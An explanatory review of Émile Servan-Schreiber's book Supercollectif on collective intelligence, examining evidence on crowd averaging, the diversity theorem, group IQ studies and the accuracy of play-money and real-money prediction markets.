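# Supercollectif by Émile Servan-Schreiber: when crowds judge better than experts

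## The book, its author and the view it opposes

*Supercollectif*, by the cognitive psychologist Émile Servan-Schreiber, is a French book about collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems, judge or forecast. Fayard published it in Paris in October 2018 with the subtitle *la nouvelle puissance de nos intelligences* ("the new power of our intelligences"). Servan-Schreiber argues that a group can judge and forecast better than its members, and often better than experts, provided that the members hold different opinions, form them without copying one another, and use an objective rule to combine them into one.

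The title is Servan-Schreiber's own word for collective intelligence at the scale of the web, where hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of people produce something intelligent together. He defined it this way in *Mesures, démesures et modèles de l'intelligence collective*, a talk he gave in November 2025 at the Institut Diderot, a French think tank. He used it a little more loosely in a May 2020 interview with the newspaper *Les Echos*, where it meant a manager using digital tools to consult as many employees as possible before deciding. The interview is among the documents in CNFPT's *L'intelligence peut-elle être collective ?* (2021), an examination dossier for future heads of French public libraries.

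The book is 210 pages long, including seven of bibliography, and Fayard aimed it at general readers. Its catalogue summary opens with the claim that groups have an intelligence of their own and that researchers have recently learned to measure their IQ. The questions that follow are why groups with more women are shrewder, how to draw on the wisdom of a crowd without falling into conformism, why diversity makes people more intelligent, how companies can profit from it, whether it could revive democracy, and why American spies are so interested. The book's examples include Boeing, artificial intelligence, the CIA and Emmanuel Macron, and the last chapter is about democracy. Servan-Schreiber found the book on bookshops' health and wellbeing shelves, next to a self-help programme against depression. He was surprised, but decided the placement made sense because other people's opinions can also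 make an individual reader more intelligent.

### The author and his business

Servan-Schreiber, born in 1963, comes from a family of press founders. His grandfather created *Les Echos*, his father the weekly *L'Express* and his uncle the business magazine *L'Expansion*, he said in Agenda Pública's interview *Can a citizen network predict the future of war* (2026). He went into science instead, taking a degree in computer science and then, in 1991, a doctorate in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon University. His teachers there included Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written the first artificial intelligence program in 1956. They held that a psychological theory nobody could write as a running program was too vague or false. Servan-Schreiber says that anyone who studies thought in that much detail finds collectives everywhere, beginning with the 80 billion neurons of a brain.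 This training probably helps explain why, in the book, he treats a crowd as an engineer would, as a set of parts whose output depends on how they are connected.

Servan-Schreiber first worked as an AI engineer at the software company Ilog, during the AI slump of the 1990s, when "everybody thought we were clowns", as he told Agenda Pública. He then co-authored two science CD-ROMs featuring 18 prominent researchers, eight of them Nobel laureates, according to a company biography, Vator's *Emile Servan-Schreiber*. While working as a journalist, he came across an article suggesting that software could not yet predict events by reading the web, but that the many people the web had already connected might be able to.

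In 2000 Servan-Schreiber and Maurice Balick founded NewsFutures, a company that ran prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. It was renamed Lumenogic in 2010, when consultants joined to professionalise its advisory side (Hypermind, *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence*), and became Hypermind in 2019. A public market called Hypermind had existed since May 2014 (Hypermind, 2026), which is why the 2018 author's note describes him as running both Lumenogic and Hypermind.

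Servan-Schreiber sells the methods the book recommends through his company, Hypermind. Under the heading *Collective intelligence tools for decision makers, since 2000*, the company's website offers one platform for forecasting by crowds and another for collecting and ranking ideas. The second grew out of a system the firm built in 2008, which hundreds of technical staff at InterContinental Hotels used to propose new services and filter one another's ideas. In March 2026 the company announced an alliance with beBartlet, a Spanish public affairs consultancy, to sell forecasts to clients across Europe. Servan-Schreiber has watched forecasters work on more than a thousand real questions, as few academic psychologists have, but he also has a commercial reason to remember the times the crowd won. Much of the evidence on how well his platforms perform comes from the company that markets them, so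 results he has published with outside researchers deserve more weight than figures from the firm alone.

### Le Bon's crowd and the lone genius

The view the book opposes has a classic text. Gustave Le Bon, a French writer on social psychology, published *Psychologie des foules* in 1895. Among the special traits of crowds he listed impulsiveness, irritability, an inability to reason, a lack of judgement and critical spirit, and exaggerated feelings, and he added that one finds the same traits in beings belonging to "lower forms of evolution". The passage appears in APM's *100 cobayes*, a write-up of a workshop for company heads. Section headings in the 1905 edition of Le Bon's *Psychologie des foules* add intolerance and authoritarianism, and one chapter deals with the religious form that all the convictions of crowds take. Servan-Schreiber reads the book partly as a manual of manipulation,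 and says that it still serves to train the French political class, notably at Sciences Po, the Paris school of political studies. (His footnote for this leads to the school's bookshop, where the book is on sale. That shows it is in print and not much more.)

Some people are convinced that Le Bon was right without having read him. André Comte-Sponville, the philosopher who directs the Institut Diderot, admits in his foreword to the 2025 talk that he had been one of them. He had thought it obvious that when people gather, their passions add up or multiply, while their intelligences tend to subtract from one another.

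Servan-Schreiber also opposes a second belief, that good answers come from exceptional individuals. According to a November 2019 *L'Express* article in the CNFPT dossier, he complains that Western culture and institutions are steeped in a "cult of individual genius". In the *Les Echos* interview he said people should drop the idea of "providential brains" with all the solutions, whether at the Boston Consulting Group, in the office of the then prime minister Édouard Philippe or at the head of a large company. This belief often accompanies Le Bon's view of crowds, but it is much harder to refute, because one has to show that the crowd does better than the gifted individual people would otherwise have asked, and not only that a crowd can sometimes reason.

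Servan-Schreiber readily concedes to Le Bon that crowds can be idiotic, adding that "it is even their natural state", but he argues that organisation changes them. He gives the example of termites. One termite has about 250,000 neurons and can design almost nothing, while a colony of a million can raise a mud cathedral of arches and spires. The colony has some 250 billion neurons in total, and the architect Antoni Gaudí designed the Sagrada Família with roughly a third as many. On this account, numbers help, but the denser and better structured connections inside one human head matter more. He calls collective intelligence "artificial" because people do not become intelligent together merely by being together.

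Le Bon and Servan-Schreiber do not contradict each other much. Le Bon was describing people seized by a common feeling. Servan-Schreiber's best cases involve people who need never meet and who each write down a judgement for somebody else to collect, like the visitors to an English livestock fair in Francis Galton's example, who guessed the weight of an ox on separate tickets. The philosopher Comte-Sponville put to him the case of a crowd of Nazis with their arms raised, and supplied the explanation himself, that everyone in it thinks the same thing. *Supercollectif* does not imply that such a crowd is wise. Servan-Schreiber is arguing against those who conclude from Le Bon's mobs that asking a great many people is always foolish.

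In the *Politics*, Aristotle compared the joint judgement of ordinary citizens to a meal to which everyone contributes, which can be better than one that a single host pays for. He added that this might hold only for a certain kind of crowd, and Servan-Schreiber specifies what kind.

### Diversity, independence and an objective rule

Servan-Schreiber calls it a recipe. The wording below comes mostly from the 2025 talk, but the ingredients were in the book. *Long live collective (and female) intelligence*, a summary of the book by the French coworking company Morning, gives diversity and independence as the two main criteria and adds that the answers must be combined by objective methods.

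By diversity, Servan-Schreiber means diversity of opinion. Nobody sees the whole of a complex problem, so the group needs people who see different parts of it. Differences of background or training matter because they tend to produce differences of opinion, and a varied group whose members all gave the same answer would gain nothing from its variety. In *Les Echos* he called this "a mathematical truth" rather than a moral imperative, with Scott Page's diversity theorem in mind.

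Independence means that people form their judgements without copying one another. In a sentence quoted by *L'Express*, Servan-Schreiber writes that "only when each person thinks independently can the collective be intelligent." He considers this the hardest condition to meet because people naturally conform. He thinks this tendency evolved because ancestors who stayed with the group lived long enough to have children, while those who wandered off did not. This explanation is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it, though his practical advice does not depend on it. He recommends rules that free people to differ. Anonymity removes the fear of reprisal, and an appointed devil's advocate can attack a proposal without anyone taking it personally. He also told *Les Echos* that brainstorming in an ordinary company works much less well than letting people think alone before they talk.

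Aggregation turns the many judgements into one. It has to be objective, meaning that a procedure fixed in advance combines the judgements, rather than a chairman summing up the mood of the room. Servan-Schreiber's example of a group that lacks aggregation is the French National Assembly, whose deputies, he says, are diverse but have no working mechanism for turning their very divergent opinions into a collective one.

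Servan-Schreiber therefore opposes aiming for consensus, which he says kills collective intelligence "in the egg". A group that must agree before it can conclude puts pressure on dissenters to give way, so it never takes their knowledge into account. In a 2014 article also included in the CNFPT dossier, the sociologist Christian Morel reports experiments in which discussion confirmed a mistaken majority in its error and led the minority that was right to doubt itself. He also cites political scientists who studied a Swiss party that took many of its decisions by apparent consensus. When they later questioned the participants one by one, they found that half of those decisions had only minority support.

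Morel's article supports Servan-Schreiber's diagnosis better than his remedy. Morel picks most of his cases, such as the Challenger launch and the Bay of Pigs, because they went wrong, so they don't show how often discussion leads groups to a good decision. His own remedy is more and better discussion, with organised contradiction, after which one person decides. For example, the captain asks the co-pilot how much fuel to load before giving an opinion, then makes the decision. Servan-Schreiber would presumably accept this for a cockpit. He praises small groups whose members listen well and share the speaking time evenly. He objects to using agreement to reach a verdict, but this still allows plenty of discussion beforehand.

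The recipe also leaves out the condition that the people consulted need at least some knowledge of the subject. Servan-Schreiber stated it after the 2025 talk, when Serge Romana, a professor of medicine, asked how to choose them. Romana objected that the people guessing the weight of the ox had no such knowledge. Servan-Schreiber replied that they did, because they were visiting an agricultural fair and had paid to enter the contest, so they must have thought they had a chance. Hypermind similarly invites everyone, lets people select themselves, and over time reduces the influence of those who are often wrong. This policy is sensible, but it means that the crowd in his examples is seldom a sample of the public, which matters when he proposes to apply the method to a whole electorate.

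### A vote, an average or a bet

Servan-Schreiber prescribes a vote when a group has to choose, an average when it has to estimate a quantity, and bets when it has to forecast.

Mehdi Moussaïd, a crowd researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, demonstrates voting in a workshop that APM describes. He has a hundred people take an IQ test. Individuals get 61% of the answers right and the best scorers 87%, but the answers with the most votes are always right, because the wrong answers are spread over several options while the right ones all go to the same option. Voting fails when many people make the same mistake. For example, most people think the capital of Côte d'Ivoire is Abidjan, but it is Yamoussoukro. To correct for this, Moussaïd also asks people what they think most others will answer. He then keeps the choice of those whose two answers differ, since they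 usually know something that they expect the others not to know.

Servan-Schreiber demonstrated averaging on his own audience. He showed them a drawing of a brain made of little human figures and gave them a minute to estimate the number of figures by picking one of six ranges between 100 and 400. The true number was 277. Only 26% chose the right range, 250 to 300, yet the median answer (the middle one when all are put in order) fell inside it. He presented this as a small miracle, but it is weak evidence, because people picking ranges at random would have put the median at about 250, the lower edge of the correct range. The same figures are a good argument for matching the rule for combining answers to the task, though he did not develop this point. The most popular range was 300 to 350, chosen by 33%, so a vote would have given the wrong answer.

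His example of a forecast dates from early March 2020, before the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. In a contest that Hypermind ran with Johns Hopkins University, several hundred people, most of them public health professionals, forecast how many countries would report at least 1,000 cases of COVID-19 before April. They gave a probability to each possible level of severity. This was a prediction poll, in which people receive a score for the probabilities they state, rather than a prediction market, in which they trade contracts with each other. Servan-Schreiber counts both as betting, because in both a person gains by being right and loses by being wrong. He also likes actual betting because a bet needs someone to take the other side, so it can only happen when two people disagree.

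That last argument is weaker than it sounds. Betting gives people a reason to think for themselves but doesn't ensure that they do, and two people who disagree about a price may still have taken their opinions from the same source. Servan-Schreiber himself told Agenda Pública that betting on American presidential elections became less efficient after Gallup introduced modern polling in 1936, because bettors followed the polls, including bad ones.

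## When many judgements beat one expert

Servan-Schreiber's favourite example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition, where visitors could enter a contest to guess how heavy an ox was. Visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card, on which they wrote their guess of what the ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. He took the middle guess as the crowd's verdict because a majority of the competitors would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that this median was 1207 lb and the dressed ox weighed 1198 lb, an error of 9 lb, or 0.8%.

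All three numbers are slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the middle card read 1208 lb, while the organiser's letter gave the weight as 1197 lb. The median therefore missed by 11 lb. Galton, who was 85, seems to have noticed that the numbers in his draft were inconsistent and then corrected the wrong four-digit one. The mean, which he published only after a reader asked about it, was 1197 lb, exactly the true weight.

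That perfect score helped make the story famous, but it depends on choosing the mean with hindsight. The crowd's error was 0.9% under the rule Galton defended on principle. This is still very good, as his table of estimates implies that only about one competitor in nine came closer.

Nobody recorded the entrants' occupations, so the ox contest can't show whether ignorant people are collectively wise. F. H. Perry-Coste, a reader from Cornwall, where such contests were popular, suspected that the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle, which would make the result a *vox expertorum*, the voice of the experts. In *Ballot Box* (1907), Galton replied that he had inferred the presence of many non-experts from the number of entrants, the wild guesses at both ends and the public's taste for betting on things it knows little about, but that he had "no facts"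 with which to test this. In his 2025 talk, Servan-Schreiber still described most of the 787 as evidently not specialists, though he told Romana afterwards that they must have known something.

For *Supercollectif*, Servan-Schreiber went back to Galton's data to see how smaller crowds would have done. One person was wrong by 4.5% on average. Ten people together were wrong by about a third of that, and it took a hundred people to cut the error to a third again. He concludes that most of the benefit comes from the first few people asked. When an audience member asked for the best number, he answered that ten or twenty people might well find the solution, but that it can make sense for a company to consult two hundred, because people accept a decision more readily if they took part in it and nobody knows beforehand which ten to pick.

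The shape of the curve was almost inevitable. The mean of all 787 guesses was right, so a smaller sample misses only by chance, and that error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The square root of ten is about 3.2, so the error falls by a factor of about three each time the sample grows tenfold. If everyone at the fair had believed the ox was 5% heavier than it was, the curve would have flattened out near 5%, however many cards one added.

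### The diversity theorem

Servan-Schreiber explains the success of the average with an identity from the American social scientist Scott Page:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

The crowd's error is the distance between the group's average guess and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. The proof takes a line of algebra. Each person's error is the sum of two distances, from the guess to the group's average and from that average to the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over everybody makes the cross-term vanish, because distances from an average add up to zero.

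Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 80, 95, 110 and 135. Their average is 105, so the crowd is wrong by 5 and its squared error is 25. The individuals are wrong by 20, 5, 10 and 35, and the squares of these errors average 437.5. The guesses differ from the crowd's average by 25, 10, 5 and 30, and the squares of these differences average 412.5. Subtracting 412.5 from 437.5 gives 25, the crowd's squared error, and the same subtraction works for any set of guesses.

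Now let the lowest guess fall to 60 and the highest rise to 155. Diversity nearly triples, and the crowd is no better off.

| Guesses (truth = 100) | Crowd's average | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 95, 110, 135 | 105 | 437.5 | 412.5 | 25 |
| 60, 95, 110, 155 | 105 | 1187.5 | 1162.5 | 25 |
| 110, 125, 140, 165 | 135 | 1637.5 | 412.5 | 1225 |

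Servan-Schreiber draws a stronger conclusion from the identity. He told his audience that the less people agree with each other, the more likely the group is to be right, and that a group can make up for missing expertise with more diversity because the two terms carry the same weight. That would follow if diversity could increase without changing individual error. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, object that the two quantities do not move independently. The second row of the table illustrates this, since the people who moved away from the group's average also moved away from the truth.

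A weaker but useful claim still holds. The crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, and between two groups whose members are equally accurate, the group that disagrees more has the more accurate average guess. An organiser therefore gains by recruiting people who are at least as skilled and have other sources of information. The identity does not support Servan-Schreiber's condition that people judge independently. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the identity holds for any set of guesses, including guesses that people have copied from each other.

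The third row of the table adds 30 to each of the original guesses. The four people disagree exactly as much as before, but they now share a bias that averaging can't remove. Servan-Schreiber says that when he overestimates, there is a good chance that somebody else underestimates by the same amount. That is an assumption about people, not part of the theorem. Each guess contains a shared error and an individual one, and averaging more guesses shrinks the individual errors until only the shared one is left. A shared error is easy to create. Reia and Fontanari cite the example of guessing the number of sweets in a jar, where groups that have just heard the number 400 guess very differently from groups that have heard 800.

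Reia and Fontanari also checked how often this matters in practice, using 8,650 sets of forecasts from a survey in which professional economists predict American indicators such as GDP. A typical set had a few dozen economists. The average forecast beat every individual in 1.7% of cases and beat most of them in 66.8%. In one case 85% of the economists did better than their own average, because four wild forecasts out of 39 had skewed it. The two physicists then simulated forecasters who disagreed as much as the economists but whose guesses were scattered around the true value. Without the economists' shared bias, the simulated crowd's average beat most of its members in 99.8% of cases.

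These figures are awkward for Hypermind, which promises in its online forecasting course that a well-organised crowd "can be smarter than even its smartest member". That can happen, but it seldom did among these economists. Reia and Fontanari go further and attribute the fame of crowds to selective attention, meaning that people remember the successes. That seems too harsh. They count how often the average wins but not by how much, and anyone who wants to beat the average regularly has to know in advance which economist will be right each time. They also found that the crowd's error tended to be larger when the economists disagreed more. But their simulated unbiased crowds showed the same pattern, so it isn't evidence that disagreement does harm, and hard questions probably increase both disagreement and error.

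### How many students make a lawyer?

Servan-Schreiber's best illustration of diversity replacing expertise is a study he attributes to Stanford Law School. In *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts*, Jacobson, Dobbs‐Marsh and colleagues (2011) had law students and experienced trial attorneys estimate the verdicts of real juries, then averaged random samples of the estimates. By Servan-Schreiber's account, an experienced lawyer was twice as accurate as a brilliant student, the average of 14 students equalled one lawyer, and it took 43 students to equal the average of two lawyers.

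It took a surprisingly large number of students, 14, to match the lawyer. If their errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging four students' judgements would have halved the typical error and been enough. The need for 14 suggests that the students were making some of the same mistakes. On a rough calculation from these figures, about a fifth of a student's squared error was common to all of them, so even an unlimited number of students would be only about 12% more accurate than one lawyer. Servan-Schreiber's claim that more students can do much better than the expert is therefore doubtful on his own figures.

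The study shows that enough people with some training, in this case law students, can stand in for an expert. But the number needed rises quickly, since matching the addition of one more lawyer took another 29 students. Servan-Schreiber sensibly treats expertise and diversity as both interchangeable and complementary, and would ideally consult many experts who look at the problem differently. Jacobson and colleagues found that the first additional estimate brought the largest relative benefit, which supports getting a second opinion. They also found that both students and experienced attorneys gave their partner's estimate too little weight, and that the attorneys gave it less than the students did. This supports Servan-Schreiber's demand for a fixed rule, because lawyers who decide for themselves how much a colleague's opinion should count will tend to give it too little weight.

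Some writers make the bolder claim that diversity can beat ability. It comes from a different theorem, which Page proved with the economist Lu Hong. In that theorem, people take turns improving a solution, and nothing is averaged. The two theorems are easy to confuse. In *La sagesse des foules*, Roussin reviewed a 2012 academic volume that included a chapter by Servan-Schreiber on prediction markets. She presented the claim that diversity trumps competence as Page's theorem and treated Servan-Schreiber's results as confirming it.

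*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that Hong and Page assume nearly everything they conclude. One of its examples has four solutions worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best solver can improve the first solution to the second and the third to the fourth, but gets stuck at the second. A weaker solver can only turn the second into the third. Together they always reach the fourth. A million copies of the best solver would still get stuck, because the theorem treats copies as adding nothing. Its comparison group of "best" solvers consists entirely of such copies. The theorem therefore does not show that twenty random applicants beat the twenty with the highest test scores, although Page has presented it that way.

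The criticism is right about the twenty applicants, but its claim that no group without the best solver can outperform the best solver in this example is wrong. The two weaker solvers together reach an average value of 0.81, while the best solver alone averages 0.75. Complementary skills can therefore beat individual talent, but one has to examine a particular group to find out whether it has them.

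### The IQ of a group

The crowds described so far did not need to meet. *Supercollectif* also claims that, among small groups whose members talk to each other, those with more women are smarter. The press and the publisher readily repeated this claim, which rests on a 2010 study in *Science* by Anita Woolley and colleagues. The researchers gave just under 200 groups of two to five people a varied set of tasks and found that groups that did well at one tended to do well at the others, much as individuals do on the parts of an IQ test. They called the common factor collective intelligence and looked for what correlated with it.

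Servan-Schreiber reports that a group's score had a correlation of 0.15 with the average IQ of its members, 0.19 with the IQ of its cleverest member, 0.23 with the share of women and 0.41 with an equal distribution of speaking time. Cohesion and motivation did not correlate with the score, although 82% of his audience had picked one or the other as the most important factor. He explains the advantage of women mostly by speaking time, since fewer men means fewer people trying to monopolise the conversation. He adds that women do slightly better on a test of reading people's state of mind from photographs of their eyes, but that many men outscore most women. Morning overstated this in its summary of the book, calling women "markedly better listeners than men".

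Squaring these correlations shows that average IQ can account for only about 2% of the differences between groups, the share of women for 5% and speaking time for 17%. With fewer than 200 groups, the gap between 0.19 and 0.23 could easily be due to chance, so the results don't establish that adding women matters more than adding one very clever person. Woolley and colleagues measured speaking turns in only some of the groups, and they attributed the effect of women mainly to scores on the eye-reading test, whereas Servan-Schreiber stresses speaking time.

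In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta published a direct challenge, *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 participants, individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ. Neither the number of women nor turn-taking had the predicted effect. If Bates and Gupta are right, a group's intelligence depends largely on how intelligent its members are.

Christoph Riedl and colleagues, among them Woolley, replied in 2021 with a pooled analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a common factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. Groups with more women scored higher, and the members' skill at reading other people accounted for the link. The analysis should count for more than Bates and Gupta's work because it has far more data, though it would be more persuasive from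 a team without a stake in the original finding. The safest reading is that the low importance of individual intelligence remains in dispute, and that the share of women is a weak stand-in for social skill. Someone putting together a team would do better to look for social skill directly.

Servan-Schreiber extends the claim to large companies, citing work by Michel Ferrary of the University of Geneva on the firms of the CAC 40, the main French share index. He reports a correlation of about 0.52 in 2023 between the proportion of women and operating profitability, and says that companies with more women often do better because they are more innovative. A correlation across forty companies cannot establish that explanation. Profitable companies may find it easier to recruit and keep women, or something else about the business may cause both. The experiment on small groups cannot establish it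 either, because it measured conversations among a handful of people.

### Does talking help or harm?

The praise of listening is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Servan-Schreiber ended his 2025 talk by saying that a group is intelligent when it asks each person, and each person is intelligent when they ask the group. But if everybody asks the group first, no independent judgements remain to collect. The results of two experiments seem to conflict on how much this matters.

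In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Some saw none of the other students' answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. Among those who saw other people's answers, the estimates converged and confidence rose, but the collective estimate did not improve. By the diversity theorem, if the spread of answers shrinks and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen, so copying did help the average student. But it would have misled anyone relying on the group, who would have taken the students' confidence and close agreement as a sign that they were right.

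Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported the opposite result in 2018, from an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Participants first answered general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions and tried to agree on an answer to each. The average of the groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the answers people had given alone, even when it included only four groups, or twenty people.

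The theory of shared bias helps explain this. Once thousands of people have answered, their private errors mostly cancel out and the error they share remains. A larger crowd would not have reduced that shared error, but discussion apparently did. In Buenos Aires people could give reasons, so somebody who knew how tall a storey is could work out an estimate aloud and the others could judge whether it made sense. The students in Zurich saw only numbers, which gave no clue whether the people behind them knew anything. The groups in Buenos Aires also stayed separate, so one group's mistake did not spread to the others. Both experiments used questions with known answers, and it is less certain that five people would argue as productively about a company's strategy with their boss at the table.

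Servan-Schreiber can accept most of this, since he already recommends that people think alone before they talk, as they did in Buenos Aires. The part about agreement is harder for him to accept, because he opposes aiming for consensus, and here small groups aimed for it and did better. In the study of jury verdicts that he cites for the power of averaging, Jacobson and colleagues also found that requiring pairs to settle on a joint estimate made them more accurate, and much of the improvement remained when the partners went back to giving their own. His warning applies best to a single large meeting that must end in one opinion. For an estimate, the evidence favours having people write down a figure privately, letting groups of about five argue until they agree, and then averaging the groups' figures.

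## What prediction markets teach about forecasting

Servan-Schreiber's main tool for forecasting is the prediction market. Suppose a contract trading at 60 points pays 100 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing if she loses. Anne gives the candidate a 75% chance, so she values the contract at 75 points and expects to gain 15 on average by buying it. Bruno puts the chance at 50%, so he sells Anne the contract for 60 points, expecting to pay out 50 on average and gain 10. If many people agree with Anne, buyers outnumber sellers at 60 and the price rises until the two sides balance. One can read a price of 60 as a 60% chance because only people who think the chance is higher or lower have a reason to trade at that price.

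Anne and Bruno can trade only because they disagree, so Servan-Schreiber thinks betting secures the independence his recipe requires. He also told his audience that, in brain scans, betting on who will win tonight's match activates the areas for reasoning, whereas being asked which match they want to watch activates people's memory and emotion. The 2018 study he cites for this is about the temptation to gamble when people look at pictures of sport, and it doesn't show that bettors think for themselves. The incentive is a better argument, because nobody can make a profit by copying the current price. A trader has to believe that the others have missed something.

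A price is not a simple average of opinions, however, as Crane and Strumpf (2026) stress in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, following the economist Charles Manski. Suppose nine traders with 100 points each put the chance of an event at 50%, and a tenth with 10,000 points puts it at 80%. Their average estimate is 53%, but the tenth trader can keep buying until the price is close to 80. The diversity theorem is about averages, so it doesn't by itself explain why market prices are accurate.

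### Does the money have to be real?

Economists have usually assumed that prediction markets work because traders risk their own money. During the 2003 American football season, Servan-Schreiber's company NewsFutures ran a play-money market, while the Irish exchange TradeSports took real bets on the same games. For *Prediction Markets* (2004), Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues recorded each site's last price before noon on game day for 208 games. They then entered both sets of prices in an online contest in which people stated each team's chance of winning. The contest heavily penalized confident mistakes. A 90% forecast gained 96 points if the team won and lost 224 if the team lost.

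NewsFutures, a free game, forecast about as well as TradeSports, a gambling site. After 14 weeks of a contest with 1,947 people, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th, and by the end of the season they had climbed to sixth and eighth. The average of the contestants' own forecasts ranked 39th. The average error on the two sites differed by 0.3 percentage points, which is well within chance.

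Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggested that two effects had cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to rich people, even if they inherited their wealth. On a play-money site, traders can only become rich by being right often. They warned that football might be a special case, because the press already scrutinises every team and leaves traders little to discover.

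Two years later, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, found real-money markets significantly more accurate for events other than sports. The literature summary in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) still makes the same distinction between sports and other events. This is a problem for Hypermind, because only 3% of its markets are about sport and 70% are about elections and geopolitics.

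By 2026 the best-known prediction markets were Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency. Both take bets in real money. In July Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, called the need for real money a myth often used to justify gambling on every human activity in the name of public utility. He had made the same case in a Bloomberg column earlier that month. He claims only that a well-designed market can do without real money at a fraction of the cost, not that money makes forecasts worse.

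As evidence, he compares Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Halfway between opening and closing, Hypermind's markets scored 0.119. Polymarket's scored 0.155 and Kalshi's 0.151, after he adjusted for the different mix of topics. Because the questions differed across the three platforms, he claims only that Hypermind was about as accurate as the other two.

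Even so, the comparison probably overstates Hypermind's lead. About two-fifths of its markets have three or more possible outcomes, and he scored each outcome separately. By this method, a forecaster who knows nothing gets 0.09 for giving each of ten candidates a 10% chance, but 0.25 for saying 50% on a yes-or-no question. Unless the other two platforms' samples contain as many unlikely outcomes, part of Hypermind's lead comes from the scoring method.

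Tarek Mansour, chief executive of the real-money platform Kalshi, announced that the company was "replacing debate, subjectivity, and talk with markets, accuracy, and truth", The Nation (2026) reported. Crane and Strumpf make a more serious argument for such markets, based largely on data that Kalshi supplied. They think large stakes allow traders who only want a profit to outweigh those who bet on the candidate they like. In the 2024 presidential race, four markets without a limit on stakes had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, an American exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and the three leading models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

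That ranking rests on a single event, Donald Trump's victory, so whoever had leaned towards him got a better score on every day of the campaign, with or without a good reason. Other findings in the study are more persuasive. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%, so people did bet partly on their preferences. Among Kalshi traders who had made more than 100 trades, the politics of their home area had no connection with the direction of their bets. But betting with money didn't produce better forecasts when little was staked. In 24 contests for the House of Representatives that drew under $250,000 in total, the poll-based model FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 and Kalshi 0.241 (lower is better).

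PredictIt traders still bet real money, despite the site's cap. No one has yet compared real-money and play-money markets on identical political questions over many elections. Until someone does, the best guess is that real money improves forecasts when information takes effort to find, but makes little difference when the news already covers it widely.

### The whole crowd or a skilled few?

Roussin reports that Servan-Schreiber, in a 2012 chapter, attributed the success of prediction markets more to the number and relative diversity of the bettors than to a small group of professionals leading the rest. In 1992, economists who studied the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, had argued instead that most traders have the usual biases and that a few active, unbiased ones set the price.

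Recent data support the economists. Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School and his colleagues studied 1.7 million Polymarket accounts, which traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of the accounts made profits persistently, and that their trades accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The other accounts produced most of the volume without improving accuracy. The researchers credit "the wisdom of an informed minority, not the wisdom of crowds", as quoted by Wilkins in *If You Bet on Polymarket*.

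Kalshi looks similar. Crane and Strumpf found that people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume in its 2024 election markets. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns. The traders were 86% male and half of them were under 30, but the prices were still accurate. Servan-Schreiber told Agenda Pública that only knowledge matters in a betting market, not representation. The Kalshi findings fit that view much better than they fit his 2012 explanation.

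The crowd still has a use. Skilled traders need somebody to bet against, and a little over two-thirds of the Polymarket accounts lost money, which pays the skilled ones. The number of bettors can also affect accuracy directly. On the British exchange Betfair, prices for the Queen's Club tennis tournament were less accurate in years when a big football tournament drew bettors away. It is also hard to know beforehand who the skilled few will be. Three of Hypermind's best geopolitical forecasters are a radiologist in Brittany, a lawyer in Connecticut and a British woman who works in insurance.

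Hypermind works by finding good forecasters within a crowd. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and gets no more after losing it, so poor forecasters drop out and good ones gain influence. This protects against a danger that *Prediction Laundering* (2026) describes in Polymarket, where the price may reflect the strategic moves of a few dominant traders with a lot of capital. But it also means that Hypermind's prices increasingly come from a select group, and after a few years most of the crowd has little influence on them.

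The largest test of these ideas came from IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, which ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Servan-Schreiber took part in the research. Some 10,000 volunteers answered hundreds of geopolitical questions for a couple of hundred dollars a year. In one part of the project, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) compared markets with prediction polls, using more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. They explained in Scientific American that they had assigned people to one or the other at random so that any difference in accuracy would come from the method, not the forecasters.

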